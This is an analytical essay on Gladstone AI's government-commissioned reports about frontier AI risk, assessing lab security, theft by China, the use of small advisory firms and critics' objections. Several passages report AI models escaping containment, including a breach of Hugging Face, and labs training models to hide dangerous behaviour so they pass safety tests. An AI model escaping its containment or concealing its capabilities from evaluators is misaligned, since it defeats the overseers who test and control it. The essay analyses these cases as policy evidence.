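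A former OpenAI researcher gave the most specific account. He described one flaw that could have given users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that could have let any employee copy them out undetected. He said security staff and managers had known about the flaws for months without fixing them, and that he did not know whether they had done so since.

Perrigo reported that officials and data center operators told the authors about two attacks. In one, intruders stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data center. The other targeted a single component at a similar site and would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded. Neither company is named.

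Stealing ideas may be easier than stealing model weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert could explain some discoveries to another in ten minutes, and that a single discovery could make training ten times more efficient. By the 2024 report's measure, one such conversation could cut a breakout timeline from 18 months to less than two months.

For this reason they wanted strict vetting of researchers, including continuous monitoring of their communications and questions about family abroad. They noted that many of the laboratories' staff were Chinese nationals, and claimed that Beijing pressures people with relatives or assets in China, including some US citizens. They also acknowledged that Chinese researchers had been invaluable to American AI, and that with strict vetting the project would move more slowly and lose some of its best people.

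Harris and Harris doubted that anyone could retrofit existing data centers to withstand a determined foreign state, even with excellent vetting. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that the country could end up with dozens of "stranded assets". The brothers thought that even OpenAI's Stargate sites, then under construction, were probably vulnerable. They also described tests in which AI models broke out of the software environments meant to contain them.

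### Redactions and first responses

In the public version, Harris and Harris removed the methods of attack, the components at risk, parts of their recommendations and most of their proposals for acting against rival countries. They also randomized the length of the gaps, so readers can't tell how much is missing. There is good reason to hide instructions for sabotage, but the redactions also prevent outside engineers from checking the $20,000 estimate, and only people with the unredacted version can weigh the full advice.

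Nearly all the interviewees are unnamed, as are the data center and the company that owned it. The authors saw some evidence firsthand. For example, they watched hackers work out the design of a small AI model solely from its hardware's electricity use. This is much less than stealing a frontier model, but it shows that this type of attack can work. In four places they offered to share more on request, twice through an in-person briefing, so the report could also lead to further meetings with officials.

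OpenAI told Perrigo that it was not entirely clear what the claims about its security referred to, but that they "appear outdated". It added that a committee of its board oversaw a rigorous security program. This response is compatible with the former researcher's account, since he described past flaws and didn't know their current state. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that the flaws had existed.

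Greg Allen was more supportive. In 2024 he had told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to ban training runs above a certain size. A year later he told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already reached the chipmaker Nvidia's intellectual property, that China's intelligence services were far more capable than those gangs, and that American AI companies were badly outmatched. His comments support the general claim about theft but aren't relevant to the $20,000 attack.

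### From the Biden administration to the Trump administration

In 2024, with Joe Biden in office, Gladstone saw the race between AI companies as the problem and wanted the government to slow it. By April 2025, under Donald Trump, it treated a race with China as a fact and wanted the government to help America win. The second report no longer recommended the regulator, the licensing tiers or the cap on training. Instead, it recommended exempting secure data centers from environmental rules, limiting lawsuits that delay construction, and having AI companies work more closely with intelligence agencies. If the government started a national project, Harris and Harris thought the Energy Department should probably oversee it while private companies did most of the technical work.

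The 2024 plan ended with a treaty and an international agency. But in 2025 Gladstone wrote that no national security professional it had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. It proposed that the United States actively delay China's progress, and accepted that this could lead to escalation.

The change of president can't be the whole explanation. The brothers did twelve months of research before April 2025, so they began around the spring of 2024, well before the election. Other events had a similar influence, such as the commission's call for a Manhattan Project and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Still, the brothers finished the report for a new audience, and it has the concrete threats and foreign enemy that Mowshowitz had said security officials respond to.

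The second report repeats much of the first. Both call for tighter controls on chip exports, research into chips that could help verify agreements, and public funding for research on controlling advanced AI. Both also rely on anonymous insiders who thought their employers were careless. Harris and Harris remained worried about loss of control. They wanted better intelligence on China's progress partly so that the United States could choose not to build superintelligence if it seemed unlikely that anyone could control it.

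## The argument for hiring small specialist firms

A day after Gladstone published its first report, Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat why the State Department had hired a private company. He said it was "standard practice" for national security agencies to commission such reports, particularly when a technology is advancing quickly and the government "lacks the internal capacity" to understand it fully.

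The case for small specialist firms rests on four claims. The government has too few technical staff to work out the dangers of frontier AI by itself. A small firm can start sooner than a commission or a new office. Employees of AI companies may tell an outsider what they would keep from a regulator or their own managers. And a firm funded by the government does not need to please the AI companies. If all four are true, an agency can spend $250,000 and get information it could not have gathered itself, in time to use it.

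### Technical staff in government

The federal government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3 percent of the listings mention AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). There were 184 such listings in 2021, the year Gladstone first briefed the State Department, and 318 in 2024. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, the government posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that require AI expertise. Listings don't count current employees, who may know a lot about AI even if their job descriptions don't mention it, but the numbers are very small for a workforce of about two million.

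The government also lost many of its technical staff. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) counts 19,519 technology, data and telecommunications employees who left between January 20 and the end of 2025, for a net loss of 17,228 after new hires. Only about 450 of them were laid off. Most of the others retired, resigned or took the administration's offer of paid leave before resignation, though many dispute that they left voluntarily.

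The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found shortages of AI staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Pentagon. At the IRS, one research unit lost 63 employees who had supported its work on AI, three-quarters of the AI governance team left, and the agency had no plan to close the gap (Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026)). In February 2026, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten positions, and officials did not expect to fill the others during a reorganization (The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026)). The Pentagon also can't easily measure its overall shortage. GAO recommended that it fully define and identify its AI workforce, and still listed the recommendation as open after the department sent a plan for doing so in August 2024.

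Figures for the State Department are less specific because they cover every occupation, from consular officers to accountants. Its workforce shrank by 13.4 percent between December 2024 and January 2026, slightly more than the 11.3 percent average across the 22 agencies in GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026).

Efforts to rebuild have been slow. In December 2025, the Trump administration launched Tech Force, which brings early-career technologists into government for two years. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that the program had about 500 people at work by November 2026, against a first-year goal of 1,000. That is still twice the roughly 250 people the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired in its first year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

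The shortage is real, but most of these figures cover people who build and run software. Few of them could have said whether an AI laboratory might lose control of a model. Even the State Department's current AI specialists seem to do other work. In October 2026, one of their managers described work on staff training and an in-house chat tool (MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Look Beyond AI Pilots to Build Mission-Ready Capabilities* (2026)).

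Experts on frontier models are scarcer still. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test such models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But the government has hired a few. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the center's technical staff as widely considered among the strongest in Washington.

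The government also caused some of the shortage itself. An agency that lets its specialists go will need contractors, but that is equally a reason to keep the specialists. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) makes this argument and calls for the government to rebuild its expertise. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, answered similar criticism by saying that the gaps in technical skills are much older than the current administration. Both are right, but a bureau that needs advice this month can't wait for the government to fix either problem.

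### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own staff for questions like these. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to tell lawmakers early on what good or harm new technologies might do. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents over more than two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

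Congress withdrew funding for the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the office closed on September 29. It had a full-time staff of 143, according to a notice from the office (1996), while the Los Angeles Times' *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) put the loss at 200 jobs, perhaps because it included temporary staff. The closure saved $22 million a year. Critics had complained that the office duplicated work available elsewhere and worked too slowly to keep up with legislation.

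GAO later took on part of the role, but it produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a new science office with 49 analysts and plans for 140. Supporters of outside firms can fairly say that Congress had little technical advice of its own for most of a generation and needed someone to explain AI to its members.

Supporters can also argue that small firms are cheap. The former Office of Technology Assessment spent very roughly $670,000 per publication in 1995 dollars, based on its last budget and average output. Gladstone's whole study cost $250,000 in 2022 dollars.

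The history is less useful for explaining the State Department's decision, since the office worked for Congress, not executive agencies. But it includes an early warning about outside advisers from Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that congressional committees got their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized". He wanted Congress to have its own office because he didn't think a lack of expertise justified relying on people with something to gain.

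### Whether a small firm is faster

The bureau advertised its study on October 26, 2022, and the federal award that was probably Gladstone's is dated January 11, 2023, 77 days later. The government's goal for filling a single job is 80 days, and GAO's inspector general found that GAO took about 103 days on average to fill jobs in its most important occupations in fiscal 2024. In about the time it takes to hire one employee, the Department got three authors who already knew the field and many of the people in it.

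Agencies also lose people who want the job because they hire slowly. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, told a conference in November 2026 that about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in government service through her organization. She asked whether agencies could hire a willing candidate within two months, because many take other jobs while waiting for a decision or a security check (MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*). Tech Force had only ten people at work in May 2026, five months after its launch.

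However, a firm that starts quickly may not finish quickly. Gladstone delivered its report sixteen months after the notice. The Department's International Security Advisory Board, which received its own assignment on AI in the same month as the notice, published three months before Gladstone finished. The board's subject was somewhat different, and the board already existed, whereas a new commission would have needed time to find members and staff. But an agency with a standing panel of experts may gain little speed by hiring a firm.

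The better argument for small firms is that they can take up a subject before any government office is responsible for it. Gladstone got its head start before it had any contract, because the Harrises could decide for themselves that GPT-3 mattered and spend a year on it. Many of the officials they met thought AI was another team's responsibility, and a civil servant who thinks that can't easily drop other work to pursue it.

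### What officials could have learned in October 2022

Probably the best single fact in the supporters' favor is that the bureau's notice came out a month before ChatGPT. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that by the time he began briefing officials it was "already clear that a ChatGPT moment was coming". He said so after ChatGPT's release, and hindsight may have affected his memory, but the date of the notice shows that at least one office in the State Department was asking about the dangers of advanced AI before most of the public had used a capable chatbot.

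The bureau's own staff could have found out a good deal without help. GPT-3 was two years old, and anyone could compare its abilities with GPT-2's. An analyst could have read the safety researchers' arguments, which were mostly public. The bureau's specialists in biological and chemical weapons were better placed than Gladstone to judge whether an AI system's answers would help an attacker.

A government analyst in Washington would have found other questions harder to answer, such as how soon the laboratories expected much stronger models, how well they secured their existing ones, and how many of their staff took the idea of losing control of AI seriously. No federal center for testing frontier models existed yet, so the analyst would have had no obvious colleague to ask.

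Harris also said that the team he came across at the State Department "recognized the importance" of making models larger. If so, the bureau understood the central point before it spent anything, either because its staff had worked it out or because Gladstone had told them in a free briefing. It paid for the detail, the interviews and a plan. The early warning was worth having, but the paid study arrived fifteen months after ChatGPT, when officials everywhere had heard that AI might be dangerous.

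### What insiders will tell an outsider

Harris credited "friends at the frontier labs" with helping to shape his view of where AI was heading. Such friends might plausibly say more to him than to an official. An engineer who thinks her laboratory guards its models badly could damage her career by pressing the point with her managers. If she told a regulator, the regulator might have to investigate, and that could expose her as the source. A small contractor can't fine anyone, may have known her for years, and can pass her concern to the government without naming her.

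Some of what Gladstone heard fits this account. A former OpenAI researcher described how any employee could have copied the company's most valuable model, and no company would volunteer that in its own briefing.

Critics objected that the interviews were not a proper survey. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment to VentureBeat but endorsed a social-media post that apparently made this point. A representative sample matters less for a report of a specific security flaw, where one informed witness is enough if someone then checks the claim. But Gladstone had no power to inspect a laboratory, and an official who received the story without a name or a company would have had little to follow up.

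The evidence that Gladstone had special access comes almost entirely from the firm itself. Nobody appears to have compared what laboratory employees told Gladstone with what they would have told a government interviewer. Some of Harris's contacts worked on the laboratories' executive and policy teams, which speak for the companies and already brief officials directly.

People who confide in a firm with access to the government may also want the government to act. The insider who asked Harris to recommend nationalizing frontier AI was lobbying him, even if sincerely. Harris came to believe that many executives and staff would welcome safeguards. This may be true, but those who wanted to be left alone had less reason to seek him out.

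### Independence from AI companies

An adviser paid by AI developers has a reason to go easy on them. Harris told VentureBeat that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organizations with a vested interest in its findings. There is a separate dispute about whether the firm had an interest of its own.

The 2024 plan is good evidence for him on the narrower question of the companies. It included an example rule that could have stopped OpenAI and Google from training models much larger than their existing ones, and it suggested criminal charges for the worst violations. A firm that hoped to win work from those companies would have been unlikely to publish either proposal.

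This claim is in some tension with the one about insiders. A firm that depends on friends in the laboratories can lose them if it treats their employers unfairly, and it may be slow to doubt what they say. Gladstone's recommendations suggest that the risk of losing friends did not restrain it much. It is harder to rule out that the firm was slow to doubt its sources, since the insiders it quoted mostly shared its worries.

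This kind of independence gives the firms an advantage over AI companies' own briefers and the evaluators those companies pay, but not over civil servants, who don't work for AI companies either. It therefore matters most when an agency has no qualified employee to ask, so the argument for hiring the firms again depends on the shortage of staff.

### Choosing an adviser without in-house experts

A serious shortage of technical experts in government makes it harder for agencies to choose a firm, and it does not show that any particular firm can fill the gap. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Some officials said they had trouble finding technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals. Companies sometimes offered agencies AI products before the agencies had a specific requirement for them. None of the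 four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, so one office might never learn of another's bad experience with a supplier.

The four agencies did not include the State Department, and they were buying AI systems rather than advice. Advice is probably harder to judge, because a buyer can't test a forecast of catastrophe the way they can test software. Officials who can't assess an adviser's argument may rely instead on the adviser's confidence, résumé or connections, none of which guarantees that the advice is right.

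The bureau had some protection, since it had invited other applicants and could compare Gladstone's warnings about weaponization with the advisory board's. It had no comparable check on the claims about loss of control, the subject it knew least about and on which the firm's knowledge was most unusual.

Brookings concludes that agencies need lasting technical expertise of their own to oversee outside suppliers. Oversight takes fewer people than doing all the work in-house, since one good specialist can read a study that took three people a year to write. By 2026 the Department could also have asked CAISI's staff to read the study, an option that did not exist when the bureau chose Gladstone.

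## The argument that the briefings exaggerate the danger

The State Department had few ways to check what Gladstone told it about loss of control. Critics began checking those claims in public within a day of the report's release. Most of them accused Gladstone of exaggerating, though they disagreed about which parts were exaggerated.

### The critics and Gladstone's replies

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, looked at what the authors had believed before they started. According to VentureBeat, she pointed out that Edouard Harris had written on LessWrong, an online forum where many contributors worry about AI, that the "paperclip maximizer" was a deep and interesting question. In this thought experiment, which many people consider far-fetched, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips eventually turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

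In a thread that *On the Gladstone Report* reproduces, Edouard Harris wrote that the team began with "concerns, but no preconceptions" and looked for reasons to change its mind. That is hard to accept in full, because he and his brother had left their previous company over where they thought AI was heading and had been briefing officials on its dangers since 2021.

Still, a prior belief can be correct, and people can find a thought experiment interesting without expecting it to happen. Weiss-Blatt's point matters mainly because people who already find an argument convincing may accept weaker evidence for it. Gladstone could have reassured skeptics by recording in advance which findings would change its conclusions, but there is no sign that it did.

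Aidan Gomez of Cohere seems to have objected to the choice of interviewees, and a commenter on the post he endorsed wrote that a Twitter poll would have been more representative. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team had aimed to reach every important group with an informed opinion. Besides the AI laboratories, it had visited researchers at leading American and British universities, companies that audit AI systems, and civil society groups. This answers the charge that Gladstone talked only to worried insiders, but it doesn't make the sample representative.

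William Falcon, chief executive of the open-source AI company Lightning AI, wrote that, according to TIME, open-source AI would cause an extinction-level event. He called this "very silly" and said that closed AI was more likely to cause one. But TIME had reported no such claim. The extinction warning covered advanced AI in general, and open models came up because Gladstone wanted the government to consider banning their publication. Edouard Harris defended the proposal by arguing that nobody can withdraw a published model, so if it later proves dangerous, "all you can do is just take the damage".

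His defense doesn't address Falcon's second point, which had better support. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, and they were the main subject of Gladstone's warnings. Even Mowshowitz, who was far more worried than Falcon, expected most of the danger over the next few years to come from those three companies or one that caught up with them.

David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, who had found both hype and real threats in the report, told TheStreet that its five lines of effort contained good policies, and he singled out better protection for the AI supply chain. But he thought that AGI was a long way off and that officials had some time to think. He also wanted them to deal with biased algorithms, deepfakes and other harms that were already occurring. In its full report, Gladstone had already acknowledged other risks, left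 them out of scope, and argued that the government could work on both those and the risks the report covered.

Bader's view of AGI is harder to assess. Harris and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia had all said publicly that AGI could arrive by 2028. They also acknowledged that companies have reasons to exaggerate what they will soon be able to build, and that regulation could do harm if progress was slower than expected.

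### The evidence and the publicity

TheStreet's reporter read the full report and made a more damaging criticism than any of these, which was that Gladstone wrote that evidence supported its fear of AI systems that seek power and escape control, but did not go through that evidence. Gladstone admitted that it relied on theoretical arguments, guided by experiments on weaker systems, and that this approach had "significant limitations".

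The executive summary has a similar weakness. Harris and colleagues opened it by claiming that advanced AI was creating catastrophic risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, and cited four sources. The first was their own earlier survey for the State Department. The second was a social-media post about malware by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the third was Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, who runs the company. The fourth was a mathematical paper on why optimal decision-makers tend to seek power, which is serious research but concerns idealized agents rather than any system that a company had built.

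Some of the exaggeration came from the publicity for the report. Harris and colleagues described extinction as a worst case. They called the timing and degree of the risk "highly uncertain", and wrote that some of their recommendations might be flawed and that experts should check them. Edouard Harris's thread announcing the report was much less cautious. "Things are worse than we thought," he wrote. "And nobody's in control." An official who saw only the thread would have seen a more confident claim than the one in the report.

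Another answer to the charge of exaggeration was that the plan did not depend on catastrophe being likely. It called for a wide margin of safety because the possible harm was severe and irreversible. This is a reasonable argument for cheap precautions, such as contingency plans and better locks on data centers. It is a weaker argument for banning the largest training runs, because the cost of a ban is high and officials would need at least a rough idea of the risk to decide whether a ban was worth it.

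### What about 200 interviews can show

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes Jeremie Harris describing the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe. A clearing house is a good way to collect warnings, but it can't establish how many people share them, because worried people have more reason to come forward.

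This effect can be large. If one in ten employees at a laboratory is seriously worried, and worried employees are nine times as likely as their colleagues to talk to an outside researcher, half of the people the researcher talks to will be worried. The researcher could report every conversation accurately and still leave officials believing that the concern is five times as common as it is.

Mowshowitz raised the same problem, though he agreed with most of Gladstone's conclusions. Of the roughly 200 people interviewed, he counted three insiders whose stories supported the claim that laboratories were unprepared for loss of control. Three would not be so bad, he wrote, if the other 197 thought things were fine. He wanted to know what percentage of the people Gladstone asked thought their laboratory was unprepared. He considered the report useful for readers new to the subject but thought it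 failed to persuade an informed skeptic.

Interviews with selected people can still explain the reasons for a concern. The best example in Gladstone's report is its warning that developers can manipulate their own safety tests. A developer that knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, and teaching a model to hide a dangerous behavior is easier than removing the behavior. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one laboratory told Gladstone that the laboratory was gaming its tests in this way. Officials could judge the reasoning no matter who supplied it, but they could not judge the accusation without knowing which laboratory was accused and how the expert knew.

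The interviews are poor evidence of how often the insiders were right. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned. Learning about the risks may make people concerned, but people who are already concerned also have more reason to study them.

Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking some of the forecasts later. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that one insider thought the open release of a specific next-generation model would be "horribly bad" because the model might be persuasive enough to "break democracy". Gladstone did not name the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company ever released it or what happened next.

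A proper survey avoids some of these problems. Two months before Gladstone published, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Such a survey can show how common an opinion is among published researchers, but it is unlikely to uncover a security flaw inside a company. Despite the large sample, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made much the same complaint about the survey as critics made about Gladstone's interviews.

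### The estimates of 4 to 20 percent

The most striking numbers in the report came from a much smaller group. Egan reported for CNN that Gladstone asked experts at frontier laboratories to estimate the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. TheStreet and Mowshowitz both found the figures in the full report, but they are not in its executive summary. Gladstone noted that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

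One of the Harris brothers later wrote that the "experts" they had asked numbered only "5-10". He called the 20 percent answer somewhat anomalous, but added that the people working on the most advanced systems had given higher numbers in every case. In a group that small, this pattern could easily be due to chance. It could also mean that those people knew something alarming, or that people who expect dramatic progress are drawn to the most advanced work.

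The question was also vague. Mowshowitz noted that the winner of an election can have global and irreversible effects, and wondered whether an AI operation that swung an election would count. He thought the figures would be "crazy high" as estimates of human extinction, but less absurd for a smaller catastrophe, such as one that killed a thousand people or did $200 billion in damage. His own estimate for a catastrophe of that smaller kind was near the bottom of the range.

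Edouard Harris worded the question differently in his thread, writing that the team had asked for the chance of ending up "on a path" to a catastrophic outcome during 2024. No such incident occurred that year, which counts slightly against the high estimates under the report's wording. But a forecaster answering Harris's version could still claim that developers had made the fatal mistake in 2024, and nobody could check that forecast until much later, if ever.

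Later and larger forecasts also vary with how the harm is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate predictions) how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent by 2050, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 percent. For 2031, both groups put it at 25 percent at most. A 20 percent chance of a global, irreversible event in a single year looks very high by comparison.

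*Prioritizing risks from AI* reports gloomier views from a Delphi study, a structured method of collecting expert judgments, usually over several rounds. The 272 participants considered 24 types of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risk is constant, a 10 percent chance over five years is about 2 percent a year, so a few such risks together could reach Gladstone's range. But financial losses above $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, and such losses need not be irreversible. The study therefore gives only limited support to the insiders' estimates.

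The absence of a global disaster in 2024 is very weak evidence against the insiders. Suppose one forecaster had given a disaster that year a 20 percent chance and another had given it 1 percent. The first would have expected a quiet year with probability 0.80 and the second with probability 0.99, so a quiet year favors the second forecaster by 0.99 to 0.80, or about 1.24 to 1.

An official who began the year thinking the two forecasters equally likely to be right should be about 55 percent confident in the optimist after a year without a disaster. If both forecasters repeated their forecasts every year, the official would need 14 such years in a row to become 95 percent confident. Starting from even odds, a single disaster would make the official 95 percent confident in the pessimist, who had thought it twenty times as likely. If the pessimist had said 4 percent instead, a year without a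 disaster would raise the official's confidence in the optimist only from 50 to 51 percent.

Edouard Harris made a similar point when he told Perrigo that insiders had compared developing new models to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is taken as a reason to pull it again. With one bullet in six chambers, the player survives the first pull 83 percent of the time, so surviving it is little evidence that the game is safe. But the comparison assumes that new models are dangerous, which the skeptics dispute. The insiders' numbers were poor evidence because so few people answered such a vague question, and they would have been poor evidence even if something terrible had happened in 2024.

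### The warnings compared with events

Most of Gladstone's warnings covered more than one year, and by late 2026 there was some evidence on each. Whether a warning proved right does not show how well supported it was when it was made, so the table gives separate verdicts on what happened and on the evidence officials had when they received the advice.

| Warning | Record to late 2026 | Evidence offered at the time |
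|---|---|---|
| AI companies have weak security | Supported, but extent unknown | Enough to justify an inspection |
| China is stealing American AI | Supported for trade secrets; officially alleged for copying from models' answers; unsupported for model weights | Real cases of theft, but only anonymous claims about weights |
| Developers could lose control of AI systems | Supported for limited incidents; untested for permanent loss | Mostly theory |
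| AI could help people carry out biological attacks | Unsupported for novices using 2025 models; untested for newer ones | A forecast about future models |
| AI could carry out crippling cyberattacks | Supported for growing skill; untested for catastrophe | A forecast about future models |
| Limits on chips and computation could contain the danger | Untested | A reasoned proposal with an admitted gap |

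The warning about security has held up well. Gladstone reported that many technical staff privately thought their laboratories could not withstand a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal their work. The Harrises told The Washington Times (June 2024) that employees worked on their laptops in coffee shops and that some ran experiments on models without proper supervision. Working in coffee shops is ordinary at technology companies, and how much it matters depends on what the laptops could access.

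Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. It had told House lawmakers in 2023 that it was reconsidering what research to publish because of how China might use it. That is some evidence of care at one company, though restricting publication does not keep out hackers.

Research from outside Gladstone supports the same conclusion. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the nonprofit research organization RAND, concluded that if AI improved rapidly, companies would need to start investing much more in security immediately. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo explains why competition is unlikely to produce that investment. A company bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Nevo also led the RAND study, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Neither measures how bad security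 was at any particular laboratory in 2024, but their reasoning is public and doesn't rely on anonymous sources.

Officials had good reason in 2024 to take this warning seriously because it came from people in a position to know, it was consistent with the companies' incentives, and an inspection could have tested it. But officials did not have enough evidence to conclude that every leading laboratory was insecure.

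### Theft by China

The Harrises' strongest claim about theft came when Edouard told The Washington Times that American AI developments were "just being stolen on a routine basis". World News Group's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* notes that the Justice Department had recently charged a Chinese national with seeking to steal AI secrets for two Chinese companies, but one prosecution is not much public evidence of routine theft.

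According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), White House science director Michael Kratsios released a memorandum in April 2026 accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of large-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. The article describes foreign entities as breaking into American networks, but the passages it quotes are about distillation, in which a developer sends a model large numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The memorandum acknowledged that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals.

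Distilling a model doesn't require its weights, and may require only a customer's access to the model. The memorandum therefore supports the general warning that Chinese companies take valuable American AI work without permission, but gives little support to the more specific claim that China regularly steals weights. It is also an accusation by a government that competes with China. Anthropic's head of public policy welcomed it, but her company has an interest in stopping others from copying its models.

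According to Mowshowitz, Gladstone's full 2024 report warned that someone could use an existing AI system to train a new one cheaply, though he thought it argued the point poorly. Officials heard much more about stolen weights than about this kind of copying, even though there was less evidence of theft and the White House later judged the copying serious enough for a memorandum.

One problem is that the claim about stolen weights is difficult to disprove. A security official at one laboratory reportedly told a colleague that China could not have stolen its models, because no Chinese model of the same quality had appeared in public. The Harrises thought this naive, since a competent spy agency would be unlikely to reveal its success. They were right about that, but it means the absence of such a model is not evidence for or against their claim. To confirm it, officials would need forensic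 evidence or intelligence, not just insiders' belief that theft was routine.

### Loss of control

In 2024, one insider told Gladstone that their laboratory lacked adequate measures to contain an AGI, even though it expected to build one soon. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face two years later were not AGI in Gladstone's sense, but the incident strongly supports the warning's practical point that a leading developer's containment could fail.

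A system's escape from a test is weaker support for Gladstone's explanation, that a capable system would resist correction to reach its goals. A system can also escape because it pursues an assigned task too single-mindedly, or because the operators failed to make the limits clear. All of these are dangerous, but they call for different remedies. A temporary escape that the developer discovers and discloses is also very different from a permanent loss of control over a system more capable than people, and the claim about permanent loss has not been tested.

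Before 2026, skeptics could fairly call the danger speculative. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House on technology, said in 2023 that "there's no science" in claims about extinction from AI. Gladstone itself had conceded that there was no direct evidence either way.

The State Department seems to have allowed for the uncertainty. It told The Washington Times that Gladstone's study was one of many sources and that the AI community disagreed about how serious and urgent the risk was. This was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2024. The breach has since made the argument considerably more credible, but most of the credit belongs to the researchers who developed it in public. The breach doesn't show that Gladstone's interviews were a better source than those researchers' papers.

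### Biological and cyber attacks

The best public evidence on biological misuse is a randomized trial, published in 2026, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The group with AI was not significantly more likely to complete the whole series of tasks. Few people in either group completed it, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

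The result counts against the idea that a chatbot could already turn an untrained person into a capable bioweapon maker. But the models dated from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with the stronger models of 2026. The trial also can't show what an experienced biologist could do with such help. Gladstone's warning was mainly about future systems, and it is still untested for them.

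Gladstone's cyber warning was more dramatic. In a document published with the report, the firm imagined a user typing a one-line command to crash the North American electric grid, and an AI system responding with catastrophic effect. No such attack has become public, but the underlying skill has improved. By April 2026, Anthropic was giving selected partners access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. This supports Gladstone's forecast of growing ability, but it does not show that the grid scenario is realistic, because finding a flaw is only one step in disabling a power grid.

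### Chips and compute thresholds

Gladstone wrote that controlling the spread of advanced chips might be the most important requirement for long-term safety from AI, though it knew that better algorithms could undermine such control. Congress never created the licensing agency, so the proposal has had no real test, but the report's example cap on training now looks much too low. When the report came out, some companies were already planning to use 10 or 100 times more computing power for their next models. A reader of Mowshowitz's post calculated that Meta could exceed the cap a hundredfold within a year with half its chips. Companies have since trained models well above the cap without an irreversible disaster. This is only modest evidence that the larger models are safe, but it makes it harder to argue that officials should have stopped everyone at that level in 2024.

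Open models and distillation create a different difficulty. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted wide attention with a model that anyone could download and that it said it had trained cheaply. If a developer can train a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one, which is called distillation, the copy is more capable than the computation used to train it would suggest. The plan's knowledge test might identify some of these models, but only if their developers fall under American law and report the results honestly.

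Another reader of the post pointed out that a legal limit on computation would encourage researchers to find methods that need less of it. A tighter limit would make them work harder on efficiency, which would make the limit a worse guide to how dangerous a model was. The plan let regulators lower the limits, but a third reader thought they very probably never would, and concluded that the limits would have to start well below the level current algorithms suggested.

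## The argument that an adviser's other interests bias its advice

A firm can exaggerate a danger in good faith because it talks mostly to worried people. Skeptics suspect that some advisers also exaggerate because they benefit when officials are worried. These interests are fairly easy to document, but no public evidence shows that Gladstone, or any of the three firms compared with it here, changed its advice because of them.

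An adviser can give biased advice without lying. When she writes a study, she has to decide whom to interview, which doubts to include in the summary and which remedy to put first, and several choices are often defensible. If one of them would bring her firm more work, that may make it seem slightly more convincing to her, and she might not know whether the money had influenced her.

### From a free briefing to a paid study

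A free briefing can create demand for paid work. The firm explains a danger to an office that has not thought much about it. The office decides it needs a fuller account and drafts a tender for one, perhaps using ideas from the briefing. The firm then knows what the office wants to find out, which its rivals may not know. Gladstone's path to its State Department award looked much like this, though nobody has shown that the firm influenced the wording of the tender.

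Jeremie Harris gives the officials more of the credit. He told GZERO Media that Gladstone "happened upon" a team that already took the subject seriously. Other applicants could also compete for the money.

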